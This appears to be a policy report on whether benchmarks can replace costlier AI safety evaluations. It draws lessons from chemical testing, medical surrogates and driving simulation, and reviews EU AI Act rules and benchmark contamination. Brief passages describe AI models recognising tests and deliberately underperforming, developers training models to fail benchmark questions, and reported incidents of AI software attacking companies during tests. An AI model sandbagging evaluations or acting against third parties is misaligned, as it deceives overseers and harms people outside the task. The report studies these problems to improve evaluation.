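For years, the usual test for skin sensitisation was the local lymph node assay (LLNA), in which researchers apply a chemical to the ears of mice and check whether immune cells multiply in nearby lymph nodes. The OECD's *Guideline No. 497* lets laboratories combine several non-animal tests instead.

The simplest combination uses three tests, each detecting a different step in the development of an allergy. The first, DPRA, shows whether the chemical reacts with fragments of protein. The second, KeratinoSens, uses skin cells, and the third, h-CLAT, uses cells that resemble immune cells. If two of the three tests agree, their result becomes the overall result. A result close to a test's cut-off counts as borderline, and if too few clear results remain, the overall result is inconclusive.

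An expert group had to clean up the reference data before checking the combinations, as the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes. The group accepted a negative mouse result only if researchers had tested the chemical at a concentration of at least 50%, or had a good scientific reason for stopping lower. It could clearly classify 168 chemicals, about 86% of those it considered. Of these, 135 sensitised mice and 33 did not.

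The mouse test itself was an imperfect reference. Hoffmann (2018) compared it and several non-animal tests with human data on up to 128 chemicals. The mouse test correctly identified 75 of the 88 chemicals that sensitise people (85.2%) and 20 of the 40 that don't (50%). The table compares it with the three tests in the simplest combination.

| Test | Overall accuracy against mouse data | Overall accuracy against human data | Sensitivity for people | Specificity for people |
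|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test (LLNA) | n/a | 74.2% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| DPRA | 66.9% | 73.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| KeratinoSens | 67.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| h-CLAT | 77.2% | 78.0% | 89.7% | 52.5% |

DPRA and KeratinoSens each disagree with the mouse test on about a third of the chemicals, but they are about as accurate overall as the mouse test when judged against human data. A regulator who had insisted on agreement with mice might have rejected both. ICCVAM also notes that animal tests don't always give the same result when laboratories repeat them, which limits how well any new method can appear to do against them.

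No single test in the table is clearly good enough, but combining them should help. If the three tests made their errors independently, a two-out-of-three rule would correctly classify about 89% of the chemicals that sensitise people and about 77% of those that don't, based on Hoffmann's figures. The errors probably overlap, so the real gain could be smaller. The OECD's experts still concluded that the combinations in the guideline's first edition predict human results at least as well as the mouse test does.

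New chemicals may be harder to classify. *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data*, a 2023 research poster, reports that several combinations of tests agreed with the mouse test on 75–83% of a small new set of chemicals, but with human data on only 37–67%. This is the reverse of the pattern in Hoffmann's table. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few chemicals and were testing 15 more. Their result is still a reason to check a substitute test on cases that were not used to develop it.

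The OECD's expert group first met in early 2018, but member countries did not endorse the first edition until April 2021, even though the laboratory tests it combined had already been validated individually. The OECD added more options in 2025 and 2026.

### Biomarkers and provisional approval in medicine

A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as blood sugar level. In the United States, a group can ask the FDA to qualify a biomarker for a context of use. The group submits a letter of intent, then a plan for collecting evidence, then the full evidence, and the FDA can reject the request at each stage. Once the FDA has qualified the biomarker, any company can use it in that context without proving its value again. Similarly, ICCVAM says one purpose of evaluating a method in advance is to let regulators use its results without reviewing all the supporting data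 each time.

The context can be very narrow. In 2016, the FDA qualified a measurement of kidney size for polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. Researchers may use it, together with a patient's age and kidney function, to select trial participants whose disease is likely to worsen quickly. The qualification doesn't allow a company to use a reduction in kidney size as proof that a drug works, which would need different evidence.

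The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly these two uses can differ. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors assumed they would save lives. The researchers first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their irregular beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patients to continue the drug or take a placebo.

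After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate and caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated, even though they had reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, in every one of these patients. Irregular heartbeats predicted well which patients were in danger but very poorly whether these drugs would help them. In the terms used earlier for benchmarks, a correlation across patients had been used in place of evidence from trials.

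Always waiting for such evidence would delay useful drugs for people who may not live long enough to benefit, so since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for serious illnesses. It can approve a drug based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, a weaker standard than it applies to surrogates it already trusts, such as blood pressure. The company normally must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can require that trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

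Accelerated approval limits how long everyone relies on the surrogate without checking it, but doesn't make the surrogate more accurate. Until that check is done, patients may take a drug that doesn't work or, as in CAST, one that kills some of them. The FDA accepts this risk only when the patients are seriously ill and the drug appears better than existing treatments.

### Simulation in place of road tests

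Driverless cars pose a different problem, because the events that matter most are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its system does no worse, and a major software update could make that evidence out of date. Testers also can't put real pedestrians in a car's path. Manufacturers therefore simulate many dangerous situations.

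The EU's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence if they can show that it is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulation can represent and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy, meaning how closely it reproduces real measurements
- correctness, meaning whether its data and algorithms are sound
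- usability, meaning the training and experience that its users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the roads and conditions in which the car will drive.

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to know how its car responds when a lorry cuts in front of it. It runs 30 versions on a test track, at different speeds and distances, and recreates each one in a simulator. The simulated gap between the vehicles is usually within half a metre of the measured one. The manufacturer can then simulate 10,000 other versions. If the simulated gap is five metres, the car almost certainly avoids a collision. A gap of 30 centimetres is too small to rule one out, so the manufacturer should test that version on the track. If all 30 track tests took place in dry weather, they don't show whether the simulator is accurate in snow.

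A car's braking follows well-understood physics, so it is easier to simulate than what a camera sees in low sunlight or how other people behave. The simulated customers in tests of AI agents were more cooperative than real ones. Similarly, a simulated pedestrian who always waits for the car would make a driving system look too safe.

Worldwide rules for driverless vehicles are close but not yet final. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted a framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the framework includes a shared method of validation. It has two parts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One part, a UN regulation for approving vehicles, still has to go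 through an objection period. The official notification (United Nations, 2026) states that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 and that it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months of being notified. The regulation therefore cannot be adopted before late January 2027.

The other part is a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, explains that manufacturers would have to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They would also have to write a safety case, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the testing methods must be credible. Simulation can therefore replace some physical tests but not all.

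The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but cautioned against treating them as proof that the technology is safe. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

### Common elements

The three fields arrived at similar requirements, although they meet them in different ways.

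| Requirement | Chemical tests | Biomarkers and surrogates | Driving simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated use | One type of harm and a range of chemicals | A context of use, such as selecting patients for trials | The roads, weather and traffic in which the car will drive |
| A comparison with a reference | Animal results and, where they exist, human ones | Studies that followed what happened to patients | Measurements on tracks and roads |
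| Rules fixed in advance | A protocol and a cut-off for each verdict | A plan for collecting evidence | Limits on the simulator's error |
| Checks by outsiders | Other laboratories and a review panel | FDA reviewers | The authority that approves the vehicle |
| Stated limits | Unsuitable chemicals and borderline results | Any use outside the context | Conditions that nobody has checked physically |
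| Later checks | Reviews when new evidence appears | A further trial after accelerated approval | Monitoring and reporting after release |

In all three fields, validating a test and accepting it are also separate decisions. Even a very accurate chemical test may be unacceptable if the law requires a different kind of information.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Many of these practices would work for AI benchmarks with little change. A developer can state a narrow use, have an outside team repeat the test before a larger study, and give reviewers every result. A regulator could adapt the rule for negative mouse tests by refusing to count a low benchmark score unless the testers had used a minimum amount of elicitation, such as fine-tuning until scores stopped rising. It could also treat scores near the threshold as inconclusive.

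Submitting old and new evidence together would also suit AI. If developers ran regular laboratory trials alongside their benchmarks, as METR proposes, sending the regulator both sets of results would ease the shortage of paired data.

Performance standards could let developers replace a benchmark's questions without repeating the whole validation, which would help because models might saturate a fixed set within months. A regulator would accept a specification for a type of benchmark, together with a group of reference models and the accuracy that any new set of questions must achieve on them. Open-weight models are suitable references because anyone can keep an exact copy, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a model that it runs on its own servers. However, the strongest models may not have public weights, so the reference group could lack the most capable systems, just as a set of reference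 chemicals could lack strong sensitisers.

A bigger difficulty is the shortage of reference results for AI models. Guideline 497, published in 2021, drew on 168 chemicals with clear mouse results, while only a handful of AI models have gone through a laboratory trial with novices. Chemicals also stay the same, whereas AI developers may release several generations of models in about three years, and the newest are the least like those in the validation study. The preference for tests with a known mechanism matters here, because nobody has a well-tested explanation of how answering virology questions leads to success in the laboratory. Without one, a regulator has little reason to assume that a benchmark validated on older models is valid for newer ones.

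Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform. Coding chemical samples prevents laboratory staff from favouring an expected result, and evaluators can hide a model's identity from human graders for the same reason, but neither measure stops the model from recognising a test. Vehicle regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they were running. Researchers had noticed that the cars polluted far more on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its laboratory ones. AI evaluators can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but this is less useful for hazardous tasks, such as making a virus, because few users will ask for help with them.

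General-purpose AI also differs in its breadth. A driving system does one job on stated roads and in stated conditions, and a biomarker applies to one disease. A chatbot can help with cyberattacks, medical advice and laboratory work, so accepting a virology benchmark would settle at most one question about it. A regulator would need a separate context of use, with its own evidence, for each serious harm.

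Accelerated approval would be the most tempting approach to copy for AI, but also the hardest. A regulator could let a developer release a model based on a benchmark result if a laboratory trial were already under way. But CAST could correct the doctors' mistake because its researchers could count deaths. A trial with harmless viruses can only show whether novices succeed at the stand-in tasks. The FDA can also take a drug off the market, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Patients who take a provisionally approved drug bear its risks but may also benefit from it, while the victims of an outbreak might never have used the model.

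## What AI regulators accept today

No regulator appears to have formally accepted a named benchmark in place of a costlier evaluation of a general-purpose AI model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for developers, comes closest. It lets a developer skip independent external testing for a particular risk if a new model scores no higher than an older one on suitable benchmarks and meets some further conditions. The Code doesn't name the benchmarks, so the developer has to choose and justify them. A chemical company, by contrast, can look up an accepted test in a numbered OECD guideline.

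Developers who sign the Code report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Much of what they send is confidential, so officials may have accepted benchmark evidence in an individual case without the public knowing.

### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious, widespread harm from the most advanced capabilities. Benchmarks can help determine whether a model is in this group, and developers can also use them to meet some of these duties.

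*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways a model can enter the group under Article 51. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical methods. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The second is for the Commission to decide, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Those criteria include benchmark results and the model's size, training data and number of users. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark.

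A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and low benchmark scores would be natural evidence. Much more would depend on the benchmark than a single laboratory trial, because a developer who succeeded would be exempt from all the extra duties. Such requests may become common. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the compute threshold within a few years, and suggest that the Commission explore thresholds that also reflect capabilities.

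Article 55 requires the developer of a model in this group to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, so a developer that ran only a fixed set of ordinary questions would not comply, even if the scores suggested low risk.

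### What following the Code proves

The Code gives developers a more detailed way to meet these brief legal duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

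Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own objectives (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). The Commission can still decide that a signatory's tests were inadequate. Under Article 55, developers get a "presumption of conformity" by meeting a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless describes signatories of the Code as having that presumption.

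According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. It could propose its own benchmark and supporting evidence, but would have less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

### Where the Code allows lighter tests

Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires developers to keep assessing a model throughout its life, partly through "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3", which sets quality standards for evaluations. The Code's example of a lighter-touch evaluation is an automated test. The developer decides in advance when to run these evaluations, for instance after a certain amount of training or when users get access to new tools. If the results are worrying, the developer investigates further or carries out a full assessment.

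Even with reassuring results, the developer must carry out the full assessment at least once before release. Suppose a company runs a virology quiz every month during training. A jump in the score might lead it to start the full assessment early, but it would still have to do one after twelve low scores in a row. The quiz therefore works like the screening tests for chemicals described earlier.

The Code's first recital (an introductory statement that guides how people interpret the rest) is more promising for a developer who wants to avoid an expensive test. It states that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced one, which could be a benchmark. For example, a model that can't answer questions from a school biology textbook almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a virus, so a laboratory trial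 would waste money.

Harder cases depend on the meaning of "conclusively", which the Code doesn't define. By the earlier calculation, it would take about 150 trials to show that fewer than 2% of cleared models are dangerous. If "conclusively" requires anything like that much evidence, no benchmark qualifies on the data alone. The AI Office could instead accept a large gap between a model's score and the ability an attacker would need. Until it says so, a developer would be unwise to skip a test based only on a recital.

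### Models no more capable than an accepted one

Benchmarks have their clearest role in Appendix 2 of the chapter, which covers "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares a new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its systemic risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, but for another company's model the developer needs everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

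The date lets some models serve as references even though nobody has assessed them under the Code. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Chemical regulators made a similar allowance for older animal tests.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
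- Its scores on "relevant at least state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks" are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there is no other good reason to expect one.

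The developer may disregard a slightly higher score if the risk is not materially higher, but must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark mainly replaces outside testing. For the risk in question, the developer need not bring in independent external evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It may also not have to publish a summary of its report. But it still has to evaluate the model itself, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly remove a laboratory trial that the developer's own assessment would have included, although Measure 1.2 lets developers reuse parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

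A developer who compares a new model with a reference model whose risk is already acceptable has to show only that the new model is no more dangerous. This avoids the difficult problem of showing what a fixed threshold, such as 60%, means for novices in a laboratory.

This reasoning still assumes that models with lower scores pose less risk. A model like the one in the earlier example, which knew less virology but explained it more patiently, would meet the benchmark condition even if it coached novices better. The condition about known differences would exclude it only if the developer realised that patient explanations might make the model more dangerous.

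Small increases can also add up. If each new model became the reference for the next and scored one point higher, the tenth in the series would be nine points above the first, although no single step looked important. Developers can detect this buildup by also comparing every new model with the original reference.

### The quality standards in Appendix 3

Evaluations in a full assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The "light-weight" benchmarks in Appendix 2 must meet the same standards, because developers must run them under Measure 3.2, which applies Appendix 3.

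Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test setting. The Code's glossary suggests showing this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, checks that test data did not enter the training data, and close reading of the model's outputs. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer could have an outside team repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office what it needs to do so. Together, these two standards cover most of what earlier sections called reliability.

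External validity is close to relevance, in that results must be good enough to be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The glossary suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. A developer could do all of this without comparing any benchmark scores with laboratory trial results, the comparison a toxicologist would look for first. The glossary's suggestions are only examples, so the AI Office could still ask for that comparison.

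The elicitation standard is more demanding. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario and give the model the same kinds of tools it will have in use. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which may be longer than the gap METR describes between training and release planning. A developer who runs a benchmark once, with default prompts, the day before release is therefore unlikely to meet the standard.

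Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to account for the possibility that elicitation was weak and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company whose earlier benchmark underestimated what users could do with a model should therefore leave a larger margin next time.

The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of evaluation methods but doesn't rank them or require a trial with people. It does require methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If several leading companies began running laboratory trials regularly, a company that offered only a benchmark would probably find that harder to defend.

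### A smaller model seeking the lighter route

Suppose a company released a large model in early 2026 after a full assessment, and the AI Office has the report. The company now wants to release a smaller, cheaper model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is twice the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The company wants to know whether it can avoid external evaluations for biological and cyber risks. All the figures in this example are invented.

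The company first considers how people could misuse the smaller model. It will run the model on its own servers, as it does the large one, and it finds no new way for an attacker to cause harm. If the company planned to publish the smaller model's weights, the comparison would probably end here, because attackers could remove that model's safeguards but not the large one's.

Next, it tests both models with the same harness and the same elicitation effort.

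| Benchmark | Large model | Smaller model | Difference | Upper limit of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science (1,000 questions) | 81% | 74% | −7 points | −4.8 points |
| Virology troubleshooting (200 questions) | 62% | 54% | −8 points | −1.7 points |
| Practice cyberattacks (100 tasks) | 40% | 43% | +3 points | +11.5 points |

The last column shows the largest advantage for the smaller model that is still reasonably compatible with the data, using a one-sided 95% limit. Because both models answered the same questions, the uncertainty depends mainly on the questions that only one of them got right. On the virology benchmark, only the large model was right on 38 questions and only the smaller one on 22. The difference is 16 questions out of 200, or 8 points, and its standard error is:

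√(38 + 22 − 16²/200) / 200 = 0.0383, or 3.83 points

The upper limit is therefore −8 + 1.645 × 3.83 = −1.7 points. For biological risk, the smaller model scores below the large one on both relevant benchmarks, even after allowing for chance, so the company has a good case.

The cyber result is a problem because the data are compatible with an increase of 11 points, which is hard to call negligible. The company might argue that the measured increase of 3 points is within the margin of error, since the standard error is 5.2 points. Accepting this argument would reward imprecise benchmarks, because the fewer tasks a company ran, the larger the increase it could dismiss as chance. Comparing the upper limit of the increase with zero fits better with the Code's demand for a safety margin, although the Code doesn't give a formula.

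Requiring every score to be no higher also makes passing depend on how many benchmarks the company runs. If two models were equally capable, the new one would score no higher on all of six independent benchmarks only about once in 64 tries, ignoring ties. A company could improve its chances by running fewer benchmarks or leaving out an unfavourable one, so the AI Office should ask which benchmarks the company ran and when it chose them.

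The company also has to compare the models' safeguards. If the large model's safeguards stop 98% of harmful biology requests and the smaller model's stop only 90%, five times as many get through on the smaller model. In that case, the company probably couldn't use the lighter route for biology, even though the smaller model scored lower.

If the safeguards are equally good, the company can skip external evaluators for biological risk but must look for them for cyber risk. If it starts the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also examine the Code's other two specified risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

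The company's case will be more convincing if the company chose the reference model, benchmarks and margin before testing. A template safety framework from METR (2025) has a section on similarly safe or safer models where a company could record these choices.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

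The AI Office began with formal requests for information, first sent on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, post-release monitoring and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data.

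The Commission did not at first name the companies that received the safety requests. A news agency report on cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests.

The questions about external evaluations matter for benchmarks because Appendix 2 lets a developer skip those evaluations. A developer that skipped them would probably have to show the AI Office its scores and explain its choice of reference model. If that information isn't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act.

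On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

None of these steps appears to have led to a public decision on whether a particular benchmark was good enough. Developers will probably learn more about what "negligible" and "conclusively" mean from the first such decision than from the Code. Reviewing the evidence will take specialists, and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

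### Proposals and criticisms

Vanschoren proposes classifying models with benchmarks in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap tests of general capability and efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a threshold and raised no warning signs would normally be exempt from further safety benchmarks. The rest, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then take more rigorous tests for particular dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

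This would save money, but its first stage uses benchmarks to rule out danger. Vanschoren himself warns that a model with unremarkable general scores may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Such a specialised model could pass the first stage without taking the test that would have revealed the danger. The first stage would also depend on tests for manipulation and loss of control, where Vanschoren says evaluation is at an early stage. Adding short biology and cyber tests to the first stage would reduce the risk of missing specialised models, at little cost.

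Vanschoren also recommends that a group of experts keep safety benchmarks under review, with updates likely every six months. The study relied on the third draft of the Code. The Commission published the study with a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Others have focused on the quality of the tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body to develop evaluation standards, because evaluation results are often poor proxies for real-world risks. It noted that prompts, fine-tuning and added software can change a result considerably, but evaluators had no protocol for using and documenting them. The International Network has since published guidance on this for automated evaluations, which it describes as one part of a broader field.

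RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers more types of test, including benchmarks and human uplift studies. It arranges its suggestions by stage, from design and implementation to execution and documentation. An evaluator could use it as a checklist, but following the suggestions doesn't establish that a benchmark can replace a trial.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP* whether well-known public benchmarks cover the subjects developers must assess under the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (a test of social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions written by experts). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question by which of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies it tested. On 597 questions that human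 experts had also labelled, the model's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | about 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Ability to operate autonomously | 5 |
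| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The first figure overstates how thoroughly the benchmarks test for hallucination. Most of the questions in it are ordinary factual ones from MMLU, which the language model counted as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer can be a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up.

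The small figures are also less certain than they look. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average. The check against human experts therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the language model recognises such questions. The model may have missed many, but probably not so many that the coverage is actually good.

The bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose ones that developers commonly cite in public, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer one did better. They left out specialised tests such as the VCT, and the confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators. The result therefore means that a developer can't meet the Code's demands by citing the general scores it already publishes, but it doesn't rule out that someone has a suitable benchmark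 for biological or cyber risks. For the similarly safe or safer route, a score on MMLU might help compare general capabilities, but the developer would still need a benchmark specific to each risk.

Good coverage wouldn't make a benchmark relevant either. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators look at a range of evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring of deployed systems, and not rely too heavily on benchmarks.

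### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law like Article 55, and no federal testing duty from which a developer could be exempted. NIST's guidance on benchmarks is voluntary, though following it may help a developer produce better evidence.

NIST's evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, could make benchmark results more credible. NIST runs the tests itself and withholds the data, so a company would find it much harder to train its model on the questions or report only its best result. But withholding the data doesn't show that a low score means a low risk. NIST is not a regulator, so a good result doesn't give a company permission to release a model.

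Some states have their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies largely on published safety frameworks.

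Neither law names a benchmark or sets a score that a model must stay below. A developer in California could base its assessment of biological risk mainly on a benchmark, as long as it described this accurately and followed its own framework. Receiving the report would not mean the state had accepted the benchmark. Publication lets outsiders criticise the choice, which is harder when a developer sends its evidence to a regulator in confidence.

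The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models with the cooperation of their developers, but it has no comparable law to enforce. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter made this point while praising the institute's success in recruiting technical experts. The institute can tell a company that a benchmark misses a danger, but it can't rule that the benchmark meets a legal duty.

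## Checking that an accepted benchmark still works

A regulator that accepts a benchmark also has to decide how long the acceptance lasts. A validation study covers the models, training methods and users that existed when it was done, and all of these can change while the benchmark's questions stay the same.

Some changes inflate scores, and others hide what a model can do. If developers use the benchmark to rule out danger, inflated scores mostly cause unnecessary laboratory trials, whereas hidden capabilities let dangerous models through. Inflated scores are the bigger risk for a company that releases product changes because they score well.

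### Why validation expires

Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, so that the model reproduces answers it couldn't have worked out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, compares ways of detecting this. Searching the training data is the most direct method, but outsiders rarely have access to it. Testing whether a question's exact wording is unusually predictable to a model requires less access but can miss paraphrases. No method can show that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated, because its questions may leak into the training data for later models.

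A practical sign that a benchmark has stopped working is that models do worse on new questions of the same kind. Researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, to match an older set called GSM8K. Some of the strongest models did about equally well on both, but some versions of the Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new one.

OpenAI ran a similar check on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company therefore built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 39% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the technology company noze. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so exposure in training may not explain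 the whole 61-point drop.

Evaluators can also check for leaks by withholding some questions from a developer and comparing its model's scores on the withheld and shared questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and can see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in its hardest part, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few problems, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so the check would usually miss a 20-point advantage from a leak.

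Developers can also optimise for the score without seeing the questions. They may train a model on similar questions. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which fine-tuned Llama 4 for conversational benchmarks. Developers may also try many versions of the model and keep the one with the highest score. If ten new versions are no better than the original and each measured gain has a standard error of one point, the best of them will look about 1.5 points better on average. The usual sign of optimisation is a rising score with no improvement on related tests or the target evaluation.

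A developer who wants to avoid a laboratory trial could train its model to refuse or fail the kinds of question in the benchmark. Evaluators should therefore be suspicious if a model does much worse on the benchmark than on other questions about the same subject.

Even without leaks or deliberate optimisation, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the top models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the top models are also indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, so a new kind of model may separate the scores again. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues compared the spread of the top five scores with the measurement error on 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29.

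That count is rough because it depends on how they calculated the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 400 questions counts as having 20. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

Keeping the questions private did not clearly protect against saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so this finding is weak evidence against schemes such as NIST's programme of tests on withheld data, which also guard against leaks. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of a similar age.

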